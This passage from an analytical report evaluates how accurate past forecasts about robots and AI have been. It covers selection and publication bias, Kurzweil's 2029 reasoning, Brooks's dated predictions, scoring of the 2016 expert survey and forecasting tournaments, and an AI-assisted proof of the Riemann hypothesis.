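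AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares the researchers' statements since 2000 in more detail. The most optimistic AGI researchers expected human-level AI only about five years sooner than the most optimistic researchers in the rest of AI. Among the least optimistic, the gap was at least 60 years. Some people in both fields expected human-level AI soon, but many in the rest of AI thought it could take a century or more.

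The correction therefore restores the difference between types of forecaster, but it doesn't show which type was right, because nearly all of these people were forecasting something that hasn't fully arrived.

### Why the types disagree

People choose their own fields, and that alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people each guess when human-level AI will come, and their guesses are spread evenly from 2021 to 2120. The median guess is about 2070. If the 20 people with the earliest guesses go to work on AGI because it seems within reach, the median guess among AGI researchers will be about 2030. That is 40 years earlier than the median for the whole group, even though the researchers know no more than the others and everyone answered honestly.

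AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this kind of selection bias probably occurred. It treats the gaps between the groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on the effect. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The bias also affects averages, because 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had found were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

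But people might also join a field because they have good evidence that it is about to succeed, and AI Impacts admits that it can't rule out expertise as the explanation. This matters because a cautious reader in 2015 could have added 20 years to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 to correct for their optimism. As of December 2026, the original date looks better than the corrected one for intellectual work on a computer, though the correction still looks sensible if physical jobs count too.

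Companies have a more obvious reason to name early dates, since a product that is nearly ready attracts investors, customers and staff. IBM's five-year forecasts were partly a display of its own research. eWeek describes an open house where the company showed journalists technologies in which it had invested $100 million, and Hayadan, an Israeli science site, reports that the forecasts drew on systems at an advanced stage in IBM's laboratories. IBM therefore had information that outsiders lacked, but it also had a reason to present that information optimistically.

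It is hard to tell how much financial incentives affected the forecasts. The best evidence that they did is the robot carer, which Engelberger, who was raising money for one, expected years before Khatib or Moravec thought it possible. But governments had nothing to sell and missed just as often. They had a different reason to name early dates, because targets are supposed to make people work faster. DARPA might reasonably prefer a programme that aims for 95% and reaches 90% to one that aims for 80% and reaches it. Missing a target is a smaller failure of judgement than missing a sincere forecast, though the published date misleads readers just as much.

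### Which forecasts get heard

Some of the difference between types of forecaster may come from who speaks in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people mostly announce beliefs that they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a reason to write an alarming book, while someone who expects nothing much for 60 years usually writes about something else. If ten people who each expect AI in a different decade write books about life in 2050, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so anyone collecting predictions will miss the later dates.

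Collectors can make this worse. MIRI's original data counted the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, although both men had put money on 2029. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from people who had apparently been asked to choose between within 70 years, much later and never. Only the first answer went into the collection, and the figure of 70 years came from the question rather than from the people answering it.

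Reporters also introduce errors. In 2004 CBS News reported that 570,000 of the world's household robots were lawnmowers and only 37,000 were vacuum cleaners, and that lawnmowers would still be in the majority in 2007. A year later UNECE counted at least a million vacuum cleaners and about 46,000 lawnmowers, so CBS had almost certainly swapped the two. Anyone who judged the industry's forecasts by that article would probably be blaming the industry for CBS's mistake.

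Surveys should be less biased toward striking predictions, because people with dull opinions answer them too. When Armstrong posted early results in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a reader suggested separating surveys from volunteered predictions. A follow-up post, *Self assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives one old example that fits, a 1973 poll of experts by the computer scientist Donald Michie. They expected human-level AI considerably later than the people who had volunteered predictions in public.

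When AI Impacts compared the dates predicted in surveys of the 2000s with those in public statements, the difference was usually a decade or less. Respondents to the AGI-09 poll gave dates seven years later than the statements, and Kruel's AI researchers 11 years later, but Kruel's AGI researchers gave dates two years earlier. Three other surveys fell within the range of the statements. Bainbridge's was 23 years later, but only because AI Impacts compared it with a median of 2062 for people outside the field. Elsewhere on the same page, AI Impacts gives that group's median as 2101, which is later than the survey's date.

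So publicity probably explains a few years of optimism, not the decades that separate AGI researchers from everyone else.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters want to live to see the result. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law on the blog The Technium. Pattie Maes of MIT had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and found that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed similar hopes about other technologies.

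Maes's data no longer exist, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, and the law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death. In a separate count, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 after it.

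Another test compares the forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everybody expected AI on their 80th birthday, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, so age explained about 0.03% of the variation. The spreadsheet error doesn't affect these tests, because they don't depend on who counts as an expert.

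The law may still hold for technologies that might prevent the forecaster's death, such as uploading. But human-level AI wouldn't do that directly, and a forecaster's advancing age isn't a reason to dismiss an early date for it.

### Did anyone do well on both robots and general AI?

Only futurists and the academics and engineers made forecasts about both robots and AI. Futurists did badly on robots, and the two whose dates for advanced AI have passed were wrong about that too, though Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks more plausible every year. Academics and engineers were right to be cautious about robots. The same caution led most of the AI@50 respondents to say that a full simulation of human intelligence was more than 50 years away or would never happen, and machines have since come much closer to it than you would expect from those answers. AGI researchers did best on AI, but this record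 includes no robot forecasts from them, so nobody knows whether they would have been as optimistic about robots doing housework.

Suppose someone had answered "later than that" to each of the 23 forecasts of when a technology would arrive. They would have been right about 12 of the 13 forecasts for robots and cars, which had to move around among people. For the ten software forecasts, which covered translation and human-level AI, they would have been right five times, no better than tossing a coin.

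Cautious forecasters therefore did better on robots, and optimists did better on AI. None of the types expected both slow progress on robots and fast progress on AI, which would have been the best forecast in 2006. Many people at the time expected useful household machines to come first and anything resembling general intelligence to come long afterwards. Brooks was right to doubt that humanoids would soon do the housework, and Kurzweil may well turn out to be right about the Turing test, but you could not have used either man's record on one subject to decide whom to trust on the other.

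## Which ways of reasoning about the future worked?

People who knew the engineering in detail made the best forecasts about the next few years. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing gave inaccurate dates for most things, but the date it gave for human-level AI now looks better than most other forecasts. Analogies with earlier industries rarely helped. People who argued that machines could never do a task were usually wrong, but they often correctly identified what made the task hard.

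Many forecasters gave no reasons, so we can test these methods only on the ones who did.

### Extending a curve

The simplest method, *trend extrapolation*, is to measure how fast something has grown and assume it will keep growing at that rate. The forecaster doesn't need to know why it grew. A highly successful example, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

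The method works better with a long record, which is probably why the robot industry's statisticians made much better predictions about factory robots than about household ones.

Even a long trend can stop. In the 1970 book *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler noted that the top speed of travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. More than fifty years later, nobody travels much faster than the Apollo astronauts did. Luu, who read the book while comparing the records of well-known futurists, thought Toffler was remarkably prone to picking trends that were about to end.

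A forecaster can also get the trend right and its consequences wrong. In 1998 Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. They bought mobile phones instead. Moravec and others made a similar mistake when they expected cheap computing to bring capable household robots.

Ray Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy went wrong at an earlier stage, because its starting figure was too high. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would rise as they aged. According to Luu, the true rate was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was falling.

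### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Kurzweil also based his most important forecast on a curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he argued that computers would have enough power to match the brain by about 2020, that the software would follow by the mid-2020s, and that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

The hardware part of the argument needs three numbers: the computing power of a brain, the computing power that $1,000 buys now, and the time it takes for the second number to double. The wait is then

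years = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available).

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation with page references. He estimated the combined power of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations a second, or 10¹⁶ for each of roughly ten billion people. In 2000, $1,000 bought about 10⁹ calculations a second. Reaching 10¹⁶ takes a ten-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings, so yearly doubling would get there in 2023. Kurzweil thought the doubling was speeding up and, according to Computerwoche, expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020.

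One attraction of this method is that the estimate for the brain doesn't have to be very good. If Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of 1,000, yearly doubling would make up the difference in ten years. But an error in the doubling time affects the whole wait. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that did about 30 trillion calculations a second, or roughly 4 × 10¹³ for $1,000. That was more than 200 times short of Kurzweil's figure, and means that computing power per dollar had doubled about every 16 months since 2000. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ in about 2031. (The comparison is rough, because the card and the computers of 2000 did different kinds of calculation. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use would shrink the gap, but not close it.)

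Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and not at what was producing it. For decades, smaller transistors had also used proportionally less power, which let chips run faster without overheating. Luu recalls that by the time Kurzweil was writing, people in the industry generally expected this to end soon, and universities taught undergraduates that it would. Kurzweil also bent the curve upwards by including a very old data point from before silicon chips.

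| Step | Kurzweil's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | Japan's K computer did in late 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same power | 2020 | It bought about 4 × 10¹³ |
| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | About 2025 | They don't |
| Software can model human intelligence effectively | Mid-2020s | Partly, by a different method |
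| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Still open under the rules of his bet |

The software steps had much less evidence behind them. Kurzweil acknowledged that computing power was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected programmers to get the software by working out how the brain works. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that understanding of the brain would closely follow the data. Twenty years of doubling would make the resolution a million times better, which hasn't happened. AI Impacts also points out that he never compared the speed of progress in software with the speed in hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready on time.

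Kurzweil's date still looks good, even though two steps in his reasoning failed. Computing power didn't get cheap as fast as he expected, but AI companies spent billions of dollars on it, so their programs didn't have to run on a $1,000 machine. Nobody decoded the brain, but researchers found that large neural networks could learn many of its abilities from text and other data. Kurzweil deserves credit for seeing that enough computing power would make such abilities possible, at a time when most AI researchers expected a much longer wait. But the exact year looks good largely by luck, because his errors happened to offset each other.

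Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity has a weaker basis. He expected the computers built each year to match all human brains combined by the early 2030s, and to be a billion times more powerful by the mid-2040s, which is when he placed the singularity. AI Impacts notes that it isn't clear why a billion should be the threshold, or why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough.

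### Analogies with the past

Some forecasters reasoned by analogy, expecting a new technology to develop as an older one did. Gates compared robots with personal computers, and Nissan compared self-driving cars with its electric car. Both comparisons left out the main difficulty of the new technology.

The economist Robin Hanson reasoned by analogy with past revolutions. He treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series, and used the gaps between them to estimate when the next revolution, probably involving AI, would come. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing this kind of model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If Europe had had little coal, for example, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the model would have given a different date for AI. Hanson's model therefore depends on many historical accidents. Moore's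 law does better on this test, because it's hard to think of a small change in history that would have broken it, as long as there was still a market for chips.

Some people draw analogies from earlier forecasts. The physicist Gerard O'Neill studied why past futurists had been wrong and noticed that they had underestimated spaceflight. To correct for this, he predicted in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. By then, the only space station with a permanent crew held about six people. O'Neill was right that his predecessors had been too cautious, but he couldn't infer the future cost of rockets from their mistake.

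### Arguments that a machine can't do it

Levy and Murnane argued that computers couldn't easily take over driving because nobody could write down the rules for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a broader version of this argument in the 1960s. He thought early successes in AI wouldn't lead to general intelligence, because people rely on context and a sense of what matters, which programmers couldn't reduce to rules.

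Dreyfus had no background in computing. *AI prediction case study 2* classifies his argument as a mixture of philosophy, non-expert judgement and comparison with similar cases. The computer scientists behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, by contrast, had proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that anyone at the time should have trusted the computer scientists, but that Dreyfus proved far more accurate.

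He was right for several decades. But his argument, like Levy and Murnane's, was about programs that follow rules written by people, and it became much weaker when programs began to learn from examples.

Claims of impossibility are often more useful in a weaker form. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a machine could never equal a human mind. Any consistent set of rules that covers arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and Lucas thought that a person could see that the statement was true while a machine bound by the rules could not. Armstrong and colleagues weaken this to the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which is easier to test. Levy and Murnane's argument also improves if "computers can't drive" becomes "computers will have most trouble where drivers rely on unwritten knowledge", which has held up so far.

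### Going by feel

Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive offered no model, and that some openly relied on their feelings. One reason to be wary of predicting this way is the lack of feedback. Another is that a simple formula often beats experts, even when it combines factors those experts chose.

The researchers polled at the 2009 AGI conference probably relied largely on intuition, and they now look too cautious, as do most of the respondents at AI@50. The forecasts in this report therefore don't show that intuition always makes people too optimistic.

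A reader can't tell which expert has the better intuition because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, we aren't experts in choosing between experts. For arguments by non-experts, they suggest imagining that someone else had written the prediction, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If this makes the prediction more or less convincing, the reader has been judging the author.

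### Knowing the engineering

In 2022 Luu tried to find out which methods worked by comparing people with long records of prediction. To avoid choosing people by their results, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu graded their predictions as written, with little credit for near misses. Many predictions were too vague to grade or were about dates that hadn't arrived yet. Every futurist on the list had a poor record. For contrast, Luu added some people remembered for being right.

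| Forecaster | Score | Predictions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | About half of a 1997 book |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Wikipedia's list |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | A 1998 book |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Nine from a 2004 essay |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count |

Luu concluded that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Yegge worked in the industry he wrote about, and later said that readers graded his predictions too generously. The futurists mostly had what Luu calls a "cocktail party" understanding of their topics, and remembered their successes better than their failures. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists but still expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, partly because they weren't "quantum" enough.

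Caplan's perfect score doesn't support this conclusion, because it came from conservative bets. The other scores aren't strictly comparable. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, and his score is based on nine predictions, so marking one differently would change it by 11 percentage points. Luu also picked Yegge from memory as someone who had been right, so his high score is partly a result of how he was chosen. Luu admits this, but replies that Yegge went on being accurate afterwards and that the futurists did badly on short forecasts too.

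Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s are better evidence. They gave few dates, so Luu didn't score them, but they explained in detail how the web browser could become more important than any operating system. Gates, who wrote one of the best-known memos, was much less successful when he compared robots with personal computers. He had less experience with robots and relied more on analogy.

Knowledge didn't always lead to accurate predictions. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had excellent information and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. GM and Nissan also misjudged their own cars. Armstrong and Sotala cite research that may explain some of these errors. It found that managers often estimate quite well how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it.

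### Were the futurists really so bad?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had reached a more favorable conclusion earlier in 2022. He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, with most predictions looking at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky thought this was a decent result for people who hadn't tried very hard, and rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". Present-day researchers put far more work into forecasting AI and state their probabilities, so he thought people should take their forecasts even more seriously.

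Luu's first objection was to how the predictions were scored. Karnofsky left near misses out of the count, but Luu would have counted them as wrong. Arb had also marked some passages "unambiguously right" that hardly predicted anything, including a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Karnofsky's view of Kurzweil relied on volunteers' votes, and Luu thought Karnofsky had added them up in a meaningless way.

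Luu also objected that careful presentation doesn't make a guess more accurate. One of the reports Karnofsky relied on estimated the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2100. The estimate ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, a number Luu thought was more or less made up. His warning is fair, but the range is so wide because the assumptions run from no improvement at all to unlimited free computing. Physics and the history of chips rule out many of those possibilities.

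Karnofsky and Luu disagree less about the record than it seems. Luu accepts that even with stricter marking, the three writers would score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list. Karnofsky asked whether long-range forecasts are hopeless, and Asimov's record suggests they aren't, whereas Luu asked whether to believe a particular forecast as written, and for most of these people the answer was no. Neither comparison shows that extra effort improves a forecast made 30 years ahead, because the forecasters who make that effort haven't been doing it long enough.

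### One big idea or many

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years testing experts' predictions about politics and economics. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain almost everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who use many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate, but Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

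*Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post on old predictions about technology, gives the same advice, to be a fox, someone who draws on many ideas. Luu reached a similar conclusion from studying a very different group of people. The weak forecasters each applied a favourite idea, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics, to everything, and they did badly whether or not the idea was correct.

But Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions outside their own specialities and did well by digging into unfamiliar data, while Luu's best forecasters stayed within their fields. Predicting a revolution is harder than predicting that computers will keep getting smaller, so the five-year limit may be too strict for technology.

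Kurzweil is clearly a hedgehog, and Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs fits his predictions on average. He applied accelerating growth to clothing, roads and life expectancy, and was mostly wrong. But AI did depend heavily on computing power, so his one big idea led him to better predictions about AI than most researchers made with their broader knowledge. A hedgehog can be worth listening to on a topic where the big idea applies, but it's hard to know in advance which topic that is.

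### Steady work and sudden insight

DARPA's translation programme met its early targets by improving known methods, but its final target probably needed an idea that nobody had planned for.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress through hard work and money, and people can forecast it fairly well. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually come out without absurd delays. Insight is progress that needs a new idea, and nobody knows how long that will take. They criticised forecasts that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed for treating AI as pure grind without showing that it needs no new ideas. Kurzweil at least tried to show where the ideas would come from.

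In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala's main example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If so, the count of primes up to any number stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, and that the problem's age hinted that a solution wasn't close.

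The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude came out on November 20, 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independent programs had checked the proof, and others had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

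Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In August 2026, three months before the proof came out, Scientific American reported that the problem was no closer to a solution. They were less right about the significance of the problem's age. The hypothesis was 153 years old in 2012. If we assume that 2012 was a random moment in the period before it was solved, the chance that someone would solve it within 14 years was 14 ÷ (153 + 14), or about 8%. That calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a new kind of mathematician would appear.

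It is harder to say whether the proof came from long effort or from insight. Some of it looks like long effort. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But much of that length was apparently unnecessary, because by November 25 there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to the proof's "new ideas", which mathematicians still have to explain. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it takes thirteen of the steps as given.

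Earlier results in 2026 were similarly mixed. In August Claude made progress on a related question about the zeta function, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that its work seemed to supply the "new real idea" the question needed. According to Anthropic, this was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Another Anthropic model found a counterexample to an 87-year-old conjecture. *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, in The Next Web, quotes a mathematician as saying that searching for such a counterexample takes real insight, though it may sound like a job for brute force.

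A company can now get some insights by paying for a lot of computer time, which makes those insights easier to forecast as a group. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who followed AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 could have expected it to solve more famous problems soon, but not that the Riemann hypothesis would be one of them, or that it would be solved in November. A forecast that depends on one particular insight is still very uncertain. Armstrong and Sotala recognised, when they discussed the routes to human-level AI, that a forecast is safer if any of several insights would do.

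Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well. Lean can quickly check a program's attempt at a proof, and the program can easily try again if the proof fails. To check a program's design for a better robot hand, somebody has to build the hand and test it.

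## Do forecasts made since 2015 show the same errors?

Forecasts about robots made since 2015 show much the same errors as earlier ones, with robots still arriving later than predicted. For AI software, the error has mostly reversed, and since about 2022 most forecasters have expected too little progress. Adding a few years to every expert's date would have made the robot forecasts more accurate but the software forecasts less so.

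### Brooks's list of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he counts as ending in 2050.

Most of Brooks's entries give a "no earlier than" (NET) date, but many of them contradicted other people's forecasts of earlier dates. Brooks remembers people taking great offence at his prediction that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was under 8.5%.

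In August 2026 Brooks marked seven entries before their dates because he thought the outcomes were already clear. The table scores the main entries on taxis and robots by the same rules as the older forecasts, so an entry labelled "early" counts as wrong.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | Early by three months, if Phoenix's suburbs count |
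| The same in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | On time |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 | Open (Brooks: right) |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever passengers choose | 2032 | Waymo offers this, with remote help | Early (Brooks: open) |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any home | 2026 | Absent | On time |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical care | 2028 | Absent | Open (Brooks: right) |
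| Robots in use that carry parcels from van to hallway | 2028 | Absent | Open (Brooks: right) |

Brooks's early calls on the two robots look safe, because more than eight of the ten years he allowed for each passed without visible progress. His call on 50 cities is a little riskier. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026, and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15 by mid-November, so it only has to more than triple to reach 50, though that is still unlikely within about a year.

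His AI entries are harder to mark. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the key paper. Brooks counts large language models as a match, since people generally accepted them as the next big thing in 2023 and the paper behind them dates from 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. A bigger problem is that large language models are a form of deep learning, so he was right about when a breakthrough would come but wrong that it would come from outside deep learning.

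Brooks did better on another AI entry, about programs that could hold a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns. He expected no laboratory demonstration of one before 2023 and expected them to be in use in 2025, which was about right. The list has no entry on mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced most.

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that he had been "a little too optimistic". A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast isn't wrong if the event comes late, so he was judging himself more strictly than his format requires. He thinks people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy all move at the same speed. He nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left that out because he knew nothing about pricing it.

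### When the wrong thing arrives

In early 2025 Brooks added an allowance he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something seems to have arrived sooner than he predicted but isn't what people had promised.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that Americans wouldn't be able to buy a flying car before 2036. One company has since sold six single-seat electric aircraft for $4 million each, according to its chief executive, but they have no wheels and can't drive. Rejecting them is fair because a flying car meant, at the time of the prediction, a car that could also fly.

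Waymo is a worse case. Brooks says the companies promised cars that would drive themselves, whereas Waymo's staff sometimes help remotely. By that argument, his 2032 prediction hasn't failed yet. But he counts services with remote help for his 50-city prediction. This doesn't hurt that prediction, because Waymo is very unlikely to reach 50 cities in time under either definition. If he also counted such services for the 2032 prediction, he would already be wrong by more than five years.

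People who mark their own predictions can choose definitions that suit them. Ray Kurzweil accepted a few niche products as proof that something had become common, and Brooks does not count a taxi service that gives tens of thousands of rides a day as driverless. Both may be sincere, but their readings favour their own predictions. Brooks has, however, left the original wording and dates in place, so anyone can mark the list again. If "driverless" is defined the same way throughout, he loses one or two entries on taxis and keeps all those on robots, which is still a very good record.

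### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

A 2016 survey by AI Impacts is a cleaner test because someone else scored its forecasts. Machine-learning researchers estimated when each of 32 tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a hit song, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

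Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible within five and a half years, which left a year for a laboratory to do the work. Levermore judged that AI had done ten.

He also calculated what their Brier score (lower is better) would have been if they had named different dates:

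| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore's main score is now 0.21, though some copies of his post still give the earlier 0.19. The score rose when he changed two verdicts after readers objected. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players at the video game StarCraft but could explain its moves in a game, so the number of tasks he counted as achieved stayed at ten.

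The researchers therefore showed no general bias towards early or late dates. But they were much better at predicting how many tasks would be achieved than which ones. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were, because it rounds most of their probabilities down, but they clearly didn't know much about which tasks would come first.

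The researchers' errors differed by subject. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and games. They had given AI an even chance of being able to fold laundry by about early 2022, and Levermore marked this as not done. The slow progress in games may be weak evidence about AI's abilities. The researchers had put a 90% chance on AI beating people at Angry Birds within six years, but probably no serious laboratory tried.

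Readers who discussed *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* disputed several verdicts, including those on translation and school essays. Counting the essays as done would bring the number of completed tasks to 11 and the score to 0.24. One reader harshly criticized a repeat survey in 2022, in which researchers predicted that AI was about five years away from doing some tasks that ChatGPT could do within months. The reader suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

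Nobody seems to have fully scored the forecasts since 2023, although most of the dates have now arrived. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing 28 of the 32 tasks by 2026. The four they thought would take longer were translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and finding and proving theorems good enough for top journals. For the theorems, the median even-chance date was 2066. That date looks decades too late, even if the AI must also choose its own theorems, because AI has already solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

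### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of a tournament for US intelligence. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

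Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
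| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, though by less than it appears from the last row. A forecast of 8.6% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.84, and a forecast of 2.3% gets 0.95, both very poor scores on a scale where 1 is the worst.

The same forecasters overestimated how fast climate technology would progress. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The Forecasting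 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

On average, neither group's members could beat the two simple rules of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts helped a lot, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) had noticed something similar in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, where his predictions for 2017 earned a Brier score of 0.22. He wrote that he did best where he could extend a series of numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts.

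Forecasts only a year ahead have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people surveyed about AI in 2025 came close to predicting its scores on two difficult tests, one of mathematics and one of AI research. On a test of hacking, their median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Even forecasts for a few months ahead can be wrong. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

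### Todd's review of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

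| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
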